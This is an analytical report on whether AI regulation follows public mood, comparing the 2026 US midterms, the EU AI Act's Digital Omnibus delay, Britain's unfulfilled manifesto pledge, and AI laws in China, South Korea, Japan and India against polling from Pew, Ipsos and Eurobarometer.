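AI may have influenced votes indirectly. Reason argues that people blame data centers for high electricity prices, so some of the anger about the cost of living was about data centers. Hashim and colleagues make a similar argument about corruption and job losses. If they are right, politicians could satisfy many of these voters by lowering power bills, without adding rules for AI models.

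Voters still wanted stricter treatment of the AI industry, even though they had voted on other issues. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### What politicians believed

Politicians can change their positions because they expect AI to cost them votes, even if that expectation is wrong. The Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in the messages it published for its allies to use in nearly half of the key House races. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among the subjects of Democratic ads, just ahead of crime and public safety. Among Republicans, a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

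Mills reports that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Their shift looks like rational anticipation, although the campaign adviser who pointed it out said he had not seen either governor's private polling.

The result may affect later decisions for the same reason. White observes that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of its money, and they now have less reason to be afraid. Lawmakers could also come to fear AI companies' money less, even though most of the money spent on the losing side came from cryptocurrency.

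### Attempts to make the public more hopeful

Industry groups spent little of their election money on trying to change people's minds about AI. Researchers collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs and found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The groups seem to have cared more about electing friendly legislators than about improving public opinion of AI. They would presumably have talked about AI if they had thought it was popular.

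The Senate race in Kansas was an exception. The group Alliance for a Better Future spent $81,000 on an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. Its candidate lost, but the group spent too little for the result to be good evidence of whether such advertising works.

Buchanan tested an argument for data centers in focus groups, explaining that they support services such as GPS navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already worked well, so they saw no need for more data centers. A few focus groups can't measure national opinion, but they suggest a problem with this argument. People already have the benefits it describes, while the drawbacks of a new data center would be additional.

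Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry spending made AI more visible to voters. That could have helped the industry's opponents, because most people who noticed the subject already wanted more regulation. By October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Company leaders also sent the public mixed messages. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks their warnings about job losses and other dangers added to people's anxiety.

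The government also promoted AI. In April 2025, Trump signed an order on AI education that included a national AI competition for young people. Pew's surveys show no sign that any of this promotion made Americans more hopeful about AI. The share of adults who were more excited than concerned was 10% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Opinion might have worsened without the promotion, but no study reviewed here compares people who saw the messages with similar people who did not.

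In 2025 the AI industry got looser federal rules without winning the public over. The United States has not yet had a case in which the industry first made the public hopeful about AI and then got looser rules.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected, on the morning after the election, that they would hold up to 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 261 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republican votes.

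Hashim, who edits a newsletter on AI policy, expects the election to change AI policy, though he does not think AI decided the election. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He expects mandatory testing, official approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption of state laws. Greg Casar had already promised that Democrats would summon the heads of AI companies to Congress if they won the House.

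In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that prefers light regulation, treat AI's role in the campaign, the ballot measures and the effect on policy debates as separate matters. Their colleague Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, accepts that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed rules but notes that their bills must survive a presidential veto. He thinks this gives Congress a chance to write lighter rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

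Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strict bill, partly because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Trump's limits on frontier models show that he will sometimes restrict the industry. But he would have to change his mind about broad legislation, because Congress would struggle to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Hashim's figures, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

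## The EU's AI Act and Britain's decision to wait

The European Union adopted a broad, binding AI law in 2024, but in 2026 it postponed the law's heaviest duties before they took effect. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, promised a much narrower law in 2024 and had not proposed one by the end of 2025. If public worry led to strict rules, we would expect Britain to have stricter rules than the EU. A commentary in Social Europe describes a nine-country survey by the pollster Mandate, in which 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe.

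### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring (rating people on their behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment). The makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Other rules require companies to mark AI-generated content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models that power chatbots and many other products.

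Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019 while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, also had to agree to it. They reached a deal in December 2023 and gave final approval between March and May 2024.

Two surveys from Eurobarometer, the Commission's polling program, show public opinion before and after the AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) repeated questions from 2017, and *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) repeated questions from 2021.

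| Date | Stage of the law | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | No proposal yet | 61% positive about robots and AI at work; 88% say they need careful management |
| Spring 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 61% expect AI to have a positive effect on life over the next 20 years |
| Spring 2024 | Parliament and Council approve it | 62% positive about robots and AI at work; 84% say they need careful management |
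| Autumn 2024 | Act in force since August | 55% expect AI to have a positive effect |

The Commission wrote its proposal before the measured decline in optimism. Public opinion of AI at work barely changed over seven years, and the share wanting careful management fell slightly while lawmakers were writing Europe's strictest AI law. The large majority who wanted careful management in 2017 may have made the law politically safe, but that majority had existed for four years, so it cannot explain why the Commission acted in 2021.

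At least part of the six-point fall in optimism between 2021 and 2024 is probably real, although interviewers changed their method in 15 of the 27 EU countries because the pandemic had forced many of the 2021 interviews online. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania, where about 70% of the EU's people live, kept the same method. For the change of method to account for the whole fall, it would have had to lower optimism by about 20 points in the remaining countries. The same survey found that 54% wanted government to regulate science and technology tightly, up four points, but the new method could explain a rise that small.

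Eurobarometer cannot show when in those three years opinion worsened, but a survey in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, gives a hint. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 adults in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, asking both groups how acceptable it was to use AI in seven kinds of decision. Acceptance fell significantly in four of them. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. If the rest of western Europe followed a similar path, opinion moved after the Commission had written the high-risk rules but before negotiators finished the rules on general-purpose models.

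### The late chapter on general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. The Council added some provisions on them to its position of December 2022. Its members agreed that position about a week after ChatGPT appeared, so they must have drafted it earlier. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed specific duties for developers of large models. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules on such models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers.

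The December deal kept binding rules but made them lighter for most models. All developers must publish a summary of their training data. They must also provide technical documentation, unless their models are free and open-source and carry no "systemic risk." Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

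This chapter is the best European evidence that rules tighten after the public becomes more worried, but ChatGPT is an obvious common cause of both the worry and the tightening. Baumann and colleagues show that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled during the boom and that members of the Swiss parliament raised the subject far more often. Legislators could see for themselves that the 2021 draft had missed the most important new products. The three governments that tried to weaken the chapter did so in the autumn after the Swiss survey recorded the fall in acceptance.

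German opinion that summer is a little better documented. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a government telephone survey of 1,506 people, taken 12 days after Parliament's vote. The survey asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the planned EU rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The paper used a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict others. Support for legal requirements was strongly associated with whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate, and with their politics. That is roughly what the thermostat model predicts. But the survey was taken only once, and Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of answer could influence which, so the network can't show that one view caused another.

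### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission published its proposal to amend the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on November 19, 2025. Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin. The table shows the main changes in the adopted text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

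| Subject | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Duties from August 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027 | Loosening |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Duties from August 2, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2028 | Loosening |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 | Slight loosening |
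| Staff training in AI | Ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Take measures to support learning, with no guaranteed level | Loosening |
| AI in industrial machinery | Act applies directly | Commission must write similar requirements into machinery rules | Slight loosening |
| Sexual images of real people made without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from December 2, 2026 | Tightening |
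| The Commission's AI Office | Supervises some products built on general-purpose models | Supervises more of them, with powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties | Tightening |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2025, enforcement from 2026 | Same dates | None |

The delay could exempt some systems permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Hiring software that first goes on sale between August 2026 and December 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose makers and users must comply by August 2030.

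Whether the Omnibus counts as loosening depends on whether one looks at the rules in force or at the duties the 2024 law had scheduled. Most of the postponed duties had never applied, so the rules in force became only slightly weaker on July 27, chiefly through the change to staff training. A week later, the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models strengthened them. Europe was therefore still tightening the rules in force in the summer of 2026, even though it had loosened the schedule. Companies prepare for scheduled duties long in advance, so the postponement matters too, and a study that recorded only rules in force would miss it.

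### Who asked for the delay

The Omnibus gives two reasons for delaying the high-risk duties. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were late, and many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not in place on time. These reasons explain the delay reasonably well, but they don't explain the lighter duty on staff training, which the Omnibus justifies by the burden on companies, especially small ones.

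The wider political push came from national leaders worried about European competitiveness. According to the Council's June 2026 press release, the package goes back to October 2024, when the leaders asked for action on two reports about the EU economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. In November the leaders called for a "simplification revolution." The Commission then proposed ten packages to simplify EU law in areas such as agriculture, chemicals, defense and cars. Feelings about AI cannot explain simpler rules for chemicals, so the AI changes were probably part of a general campaign for lighter regulation.

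In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the Act. In September Draghi recommended pausing the high-risk rules. The American government also criticized European technology rules throughout the year. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules by 16 and 12 months, less than the companies wanted, and did not change the dates for general-purpose models. This is consistent with the companies having some influence, though late standards would have produced a similar outcome without them.

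Elections may also have contributed, since right-wing parties gained seats in the European Parliament in June 2024, months before the leaders' call for simplification. But few people can have based their votes on AI. *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (Eurobarometer, 2026), from spring 2026, found that AI was not among Europeans' six main concerns, which included conflict in the Middle East (25%) and the cost of living (17%).

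A rise in public optimism is the least likely explanation. Two weeks before the Commission published its proposal, Euronews (2025) reported on a YouGov survey in seven EU countries, including the five largest. Most respondents thought that regulating AI effectively was a greater priority than encouraging its development. Only 11% to 20%, depending on the country, preferred to let the technology develop freely with less regulation. The two repeated Eurobarometer series have no readings from 2025, so they could have missed a brief improvement in mood. But even if mood did improve, few people wanted looser rules, and the improvement was not evident afterward. The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80% wanted careful regulation of AI development to ensure safety, even if it constrained developers.

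Europeans share some of their leaders' economic aims. In the same 2026 survey, 74% wanted support for EU companies developing European-owned AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. But the polls don't show that people wanted safety rules delayed to help the industry.

The ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs was not in the Commission's November proposal. Agence Europe links it to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, calls the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate, while the deal's supporters also stress innovation and help for start-ups. Lawmakers tightened one rule and loosened others in the same vote, after a scandal but with no measured change in the general mood. Combining the two also made the package harder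 to oppose, which may be one reason only 57 members voted against it.

The next deadline should help to test the official explanation for the delay. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the duties begin on time, late preparation was probably the main reason. If lawmakers postpone the duties again even though the standards are ready, competitiveness and lobbying will be a much better explanation.

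### Britain's missing bill

British opinion moved more clearly than opinion in the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in 2024. Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports that the share saying laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. Concern also rose for all six uses of AI that both surveys covered. The second survey had 3,513 respondents, so a ten-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

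The question measures comfort, and someone may say that a law would reassure them without caring whether Parliament passes one. Other answers suggest that many people do want binding powers, since 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

The government's plans moved the other way. In 2023 a Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators and pass no general AI law. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and Labour won by a large margin. Eighteen months later the government had still not proposed a bill, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker 2025), an opinion article by a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary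 committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and that the government preferred to find specific areas that needed regulation.

Kendall's statement left the manifesto promise unfulfilled but did not formally withdraw it, because the promise was for a narrow law on a handful of companies, which the government could still pass without breaking its word about a big bill. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had earlier said that Britain would "test and understand" AI before regulating it, which set no date for a decision.

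The Institute's poll of 1,928 adults in late 2025 asked about the trade-off more directly, and 89% thought companies should not release AI products until they were proved safe, even if this slowed things down. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the Institute favors stricter rules, so the exact figure deserves some suspicion. But only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI if this meant lighter rules, so respondents were evidently not agreeing with everything. That statement was close to the government's own argument for waiting.

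Party control explains little, because governments of both main parties avoided a general law. The study of Britain between 1976 and 2006 found that popular governments were less inclined to adjust to public opinion, which implies that unpopular ones should adjust more. Yet when Labour's support fell steeply in 2025, the government came no closer to introducing the bill, most likely because ministers saw AI as a source of economic growth and expected few people to change their vote over its absence. They may have been right about the votes, since Social Europe's commentary describes AI as a low priority for voters, even though they want rules.

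Where British ministers did move toward legislation, they did so partly to help organizations use AI. The government is consulting on a legal framework for police use of biometric tools such as facial recognition, because many forces have hesitated to adopt them without clear rules. Such a law could both tighten regulation and spread the technology, and public worry about AI would be only one of its causes.

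### The three tests

Neither case supports the simple claim that regulation follows public mood. The EU proposed its strict law before optimism fell and weakened it while most people still prioritized regulation. In Britain, concern rose but the government retreated from its promise. Only the EU law's chapter on general-purpose models fits the expected order, and the arrival of ChatGPT explains it equally well.

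Comparing the two publics also doesn't support the idea that pessimism tightens regulation, because the British are more worried and have fewer rules. The thermostat model could explain this if Europeans are calmer because they already have a law. But Mandate found many continental Europeans undecided about AI, including 41% in Germany and 45% in Italy who gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so the British may simply be more likely to have made up their minds. Comparisons between EU members don't help much either, since the same Act covers Denmark, where 86% are positive about AI at work, and Greece, where 48% are.

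Neither the EU nor Britain has a measured rise in optimism to compare with a rise in concern, so the effect of optimism remains unknown. European opinion shows why that effect might be small. In spring 2024, 62% of Europeans were positive about robots and AI at work, and 84% said such technology needed careful management. At least 46% must have held both views, because the two figures add up to 146%. That is at least seven in ten of those who were positive, so a politician who loosened the rules to please them would be misreading most of them.

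The persistence formula gives no result for the EU or Britain, because concern has not returned to its earlier level. The EU's experience still shows how much legal form matters. An American president could cancel his predecessor's AI order on his first day, while the Commission needed eight months, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of national governments to delay parts of the Act. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes these changes as the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption in June 2024. Most of the Act survived them. Britain's promise appeared only in a manifesto, so ministers could leave it unfulfilled without holding a vote.

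## AI rules in countries where the public is hopeful

If optimism loosens AI rules, the countries most hopeful about AI should regulate it lightly. Indonesia and India roughly fit that description, but China and South Korea do not. China controls chatbots more tightly than almost any other country, and South Korea's broad AI law took effect in January 2026.

### Who is hopeful, and who answered

The polling firm Ipsos has run a yearly international survey of AI attitudes since 2022. It asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In spring 2025, according to Ipsos (2025), 85% agreed in Indonesia, 78% in Thailand, 67% in both South Korea and India, 48% in Japan and 42% in the United States. Ipsos left China out of that report, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 83% for China in 2024. (For 2025,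 Stanford HAI puts the international average at 59% and Ipsos puts it at 56%. Adding China could not close that gap, so the 2025 country figures here are Ipsos's own.)

People can agree with the statement without being very enthusiastic about AI. It is about products rather than AI's effect on society, and respondents can't answer that benefits and drawbacks are about equal. That is probably why 42% of Americans agreed with it in a year when only 10% told Pew that they were more excited than concerned. People in some countries are also more likely than people in others to agree with poll statements, whatever the subject.

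The online samples are a bigger problem. Ipsos interviews only people under 75 who use the internet, which excludes few Americans but many Indians and Indonesians. In Indonesia, 91% of Ipsos's respondents claimed a good understanding of what AI is, but 43% of the people Pew interviewed face to face that same spring had heard or read nothing at all about it (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2025). Pew also found that near-constant internet users are more likely to be excited about AI and that less educated people are generally more concerned (*How People Around the World View AI*). Ipsos's figures for poorer countries therefore describe their connected, urban classes and probably overstate how hopeful everyone else is.

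Pew found far less hope in its survey of 25 countries, which did not include China and used national samples that did not depend on internet access. Only in South Korea and Israel were more people mainly excited than mainly concerned, and in no country were more than 30% mainly excited. In Indonesia, the most hopeful country in Ipsos's report, Pew found that the share of people who were mainly concerned was 18 points higher than the share who were mainly excited.

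### The G20 count

Stanford HAI also counts the national AI laws that members of the G20, a group of large economies, passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States leads with 25, followed by South Korea with 17, France and Japan with 10 each, Italy with 9, Britain with 6 and Germany with 5. China and India have one each. Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey are not listed as having passed any.

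For the 17 countries that have both a law count and an Ipsos figure, the correlation between the two is about −0.4, on a scale where −1 would mean that more hopeful countries always had fewer laws. This is weak evidence that optimism keeps rules light, because the negative link depends on mixing rich countries with poor ones. The hopeful G20 countries are mostly the poorer ones, and poorer countries have passed few AI laws of any kind. Among the nine high-income countries the correlation is about +0.3, largely because South Korea is the most hopeful of them and has the second-highest count, but nine countries are too few for a weak positive correlation to mean much.

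Like the counts of American state laws, this count combines laws that restrict companies with laws that promote the industry. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains that software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and people then check the results. The count omits rules that agencies issue on their own authority, which badly distorts the result for China.

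### China, South Korea and Japan

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has written most of the country's AI rules. Since 2022 it has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI extended this requirement to chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion, and added a security assessment. Companies must also keep these services from generating content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. In March 2025 regulators finalized rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, which took effect that September.

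China's rules are much looser for the state than for companies. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a comparison of 178 countries by a consumer-technology site, found no meaningful limits on how the police in China use AI. That does not lower China's place in a ranking of stringency, which concerns what companies must do, but it shows that strict rules do not necessarily protect citizens.

**South Korea.** The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Yoo (2026) places it second, after the EU's law, in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. The government called it the world's first comprehensive set of AI laws (Ynetnews, *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*, 2026), and it reached full effect sooner than the EU's Act, which is being phased in.

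Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the act into three tracks: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance. Companies must label products that use generative or high-impact AI, and humans must oversee AI in areas such as healthcare and nuclear safety. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, one system can be subject to both the safety and high-impact duties. The safety duties depend on technical benchmarks such as the computing power used in training, so they should apply to only a few of the most advanced systems.

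South Korea's fines for breaking its AI law are small. The largest is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing a government inspection and failing to appoint a domestic representative among the offenses. Foreign companies may need such a representative if their revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won. For a company with exactly that revenue, the largest fine would be 0.003% of revenue. The EU's highest penalty, 7% of worldwide turnover, would cost it 70 billion won. The Korean government can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, a much more serious threat than the fine.

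South Korea has barely begun to enforce the act. The International Trade Administration, a US agency that advises exporters, describes the responsible ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. Startups still complained about the act's vague wording, and they may have a point, since a company can lose time and customers over an unclear duty before anyone fines it.

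Japan's 2025 AI act is mainly meant to promote the technology. It gives the national government, local governments, research institutions and businesses responsibilities for AI development, requires the government to write a basic plan, and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister. Businesses are expected to cooperate, and officials can look into harmful cases and offer guidance, but the act contains no penalties. Japanese companies must still obey general laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

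China is the strictest of the three, because companies there face duties before they reach the public and regulators actively enforce them. South Korea comes next, with broad binding duties but weak and mostly deferred penalties. Japan is the least strict, because its act imposes no enforceable duties on AI companies. The G20 count would rank South Korea first, Japan second and China last.

### Opinion beside stringency

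In the table, "high" means companies have binding duties covering many uses of AI, and regulators can stop a product or impose a large fine. "Medium" means broad duties with weak penalties, and "low" means narrow duties or no enforceable ones. The ratings are my own judgments and cover national rules, plus EU law for Germany. The net concern figures come from Pew Research Center, and the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks comes from Ipsos.

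| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, 2025 | Net concern, 2025 | Main AI rules on companies | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85% | 18 | No AI law in the G20 count | Low |
| China | 83% (2024) | – | Registration, content controls, labels | High |
| South Korea | 67% | −6 | Labels, oversight and safety duties, small fines | Medium |
| India | 67% | 3 | Labels on AI-generated media | Low |
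| Germany | 49% | 12 | EU AI Act, with some duties postponed | High |
| Japan | 48% | 12 | Cooperation without penalties | Low |
| Britain | 43% | 26 | No general AI law | Low |
| United States | 42% | 40 | Removal of intimate fakes; stricter laws in some states | Low |

I see no pattern in the table. Of the two countries or blocs with strict rules, one has a very hopeful public and the other a lukewarm one, while the share of people seeing more benefits in the five lenient countries ranges from 42% to 85%. Germany and Japan have the same net concern but opposite ratings. Comparitech's scores, which run up to 14, agree with the table's ratings for the countries both cover. EU members score 12 or 13, South Korea 10 and the United States 4. But Comparitech gives a point for having fines at all, so its score makes South Korea look closer to Europe than it is.

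A public that is hopeful about AI does not necessarily want weak rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. They also ran a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between invented proposals with randomly varied features to measure how much each feature affects the choice. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This preference was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

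This is the best cross-country evidence that optimism might loosen rules. Hopeful publics may want regulation as much as anyone but accept more risk in exchange for growth. If so, optimism would affect what the rules require rather than whether a country has any. It is unclear how reliable the Chinese answers are, since people there may hesitate to contradict official policy, which favors both regulation and growth.

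### Countries compared with each other, or with their own past

Comparing countries can make optimism appear to tighten regulation when it loosens it, even if the data are accurate. Suppose 80% of people in country A are hopeful about AI and its rules score 60 for strictness, while in country B 40% are hopeful and the rules score 30. If hope then rises by ten points in both countries and both governments respond by cutting strictness by five, country A moves to 90% and 55, and country B to 50% and 25. Optimism loosened the rules in both countries, but A is still more hopeful and has stricter rules than B, by the same margins as before.

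Countries differ in lasting ways, such as wealth, legal tradition and form of government, that can affect both public mood and rules. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of whatever stayed the same, which is why the tests of responsiveness described at the start use changes from year to year. The table doesn't include such changes, so it can refute only the crude claim that hopeful countries always regulate lightly.

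### Rules that make people hopeful

Causation may also run the other way, with people growing hopeful because they believe their government has AI under control. Ipsos found that 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans. In the same survey, trust was also high in many of the countries where people were most excited about AI. Within countries, Pew found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it.

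People can trust their government to regulate AI even when it has few AI laws, though. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and India has one law in the G20 count. Japan has ten, but only 32% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos they trusted their government on AI. In South Korea, which has 17 laws, the figure was 46%, below the international average of 54%. If government does make people hopeful about AI, the cause seems to be general confidence in the authorities rather than particular AI laws.

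Ipsos suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people are most excited about AI in countries where they expect it to help the economy. Expectations of growth could make the public hopeful and the government eager to promote AI, without either influencing the other.

South Korea's AI act offers a way to test whether rules reassure people. The share of Koreans excited about AI products fell from 76% in 2023 to 69% in 2025, before the act took effect. If the act reassures them, the share should recover more than it does in similar countries without such a law. The test is weak, because enforcement is light and many Koreans may not notice the act.

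China is a special case because voters do not choose the national lawmakers or the regulators who write most of the AI rules. Officials cannot lose an election over AI, so the two routes from opinion to policy that political scientists usually study do not exist there. The government may still watch public opinion to avoid unrest, but it also controls the news media and promotes AI as a national project, so it can shape opinion far more easily than an elected government can. The Chinese rules protect the state's control over information, which gives officials a reason to be strict however hopeful people are.

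### Countries where opinion moved

Ipsos's yearly figures are a better guide to the effect of public mood than its rankings, because Ipsos asks the same questions of the same kind of sample in each country every year. Four cases stand out.

The share of Indians made nervous by AI products rose from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, the sharpest rise of any country. The government's November 2025 guidelines relied on existing law and voluntary measures, but in February 2026 it amended its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated media. This timing fits a government responding to worry. However, nervousness had been 58% in 2023, so half of the rise only reversed an earlier fall, and the share of Indians who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 62% to 67%. The new rule also targeted a particular harm, deceptive fakes.

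In Brazil, the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell from 64% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, and that December the Senate approved a broad bill with duties that depend on a system's risk. The bill dates from 2023, so the fall in optimism cannot have prompted it, though it may have helped the bill pass the Senate. The lower house had not voted by early 2026, according to Comparitech. Pew's 2025 survey found Brazilians among the most concerned of those surveyed, at 48%, so polls can support describing the Brazilian public as either hopeful or worried.

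Optimism about AI rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 points in France between 2022 and 2025, and in 2026 the EU postponed the heaviest duties in its AI Act. Of the AI cases, this comes closest to rising optimism followed by looser rules, but Eurobarometer found fewer optimists across the EU in 2024 than in 2021. The two surveys used different questions and samples, and either could be missing something.

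I doubt that the optimism caused the delay, which was part of the wider campaign to simplify EU law. The German and French governments had already opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in 2023, when only 42% of Germans and 37% of French people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Italy's government opposed them too, and the share of Italians who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell slightly between 2023 and 2025.

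Ipsos (2026) found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to say AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Japan may be moving the other way, since Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes trust in AI companies there rising along with use. But Japan's AI act has no penalties, which leaves little to loosen, so Japan is a poor test of the effect of optimism. The 17 countries are a better test of the effect of pessimism. If their governments tighten their rules over the next two or three years and the other 11 do not, that will be stronger evidence than any ranking of hopeful and fearful nations.

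## Large studies of public opinion and lawmaking

There are only a few cases of AI policy to study, and in most of them opinion or the rules changed only once. Political scientists have studied whether policy follows opinion on hundreds of other issues, sometimes using records from as far back as the 1930s. Most find that American policy tends to move in the direction public opinion has moved, though often slowly and by less than the public wanted.

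### After opinion changes

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared answers to survey questions repeated between 1935 and 1979 and found 357 significant changes in American opinion. They then checked what government had done by about a year after each change. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in about a third. When policy did move, it matched opinion about two-thirds of the time, modestly more often than the half expected by chance.

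Policy matched opinion much more often after large swings, with about 90% of policy changes going the same way as opinion when it had moved by 20 points or more. The match was also better when the opinion change lasted and the issue was salient. AI in general falls in the middle by these standards, because the rise in concern was moderate and has lasted, but salience was low until late 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose much further, and rules followed much faster. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that government responds to the public on every issue.

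Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson combined many survey questions into a single yearly measure of national "mood", meaning how much the public wants government to do, and compared it with later decisions in Washington. Policy followed mood roughly one for one. The House adjusted mostly through rational anticipation, with members responding to shifts in opinion before elections could replace them, and the Senate adjusted mostly because elections did replace its members. Both mechanisms have come up repeatedly in the AI cases.

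Their measure suggests another reading of recent AI polls. Under the thermostat model, when a president cuts back government, the public should want more of it on most subjects at once. The recent rise in demand for AI regulation came during such a presidency, so some of it may have had little to do with AI. If so, that part of the increase could fade under a president who regulates more, even if AI becomes no less worrying.

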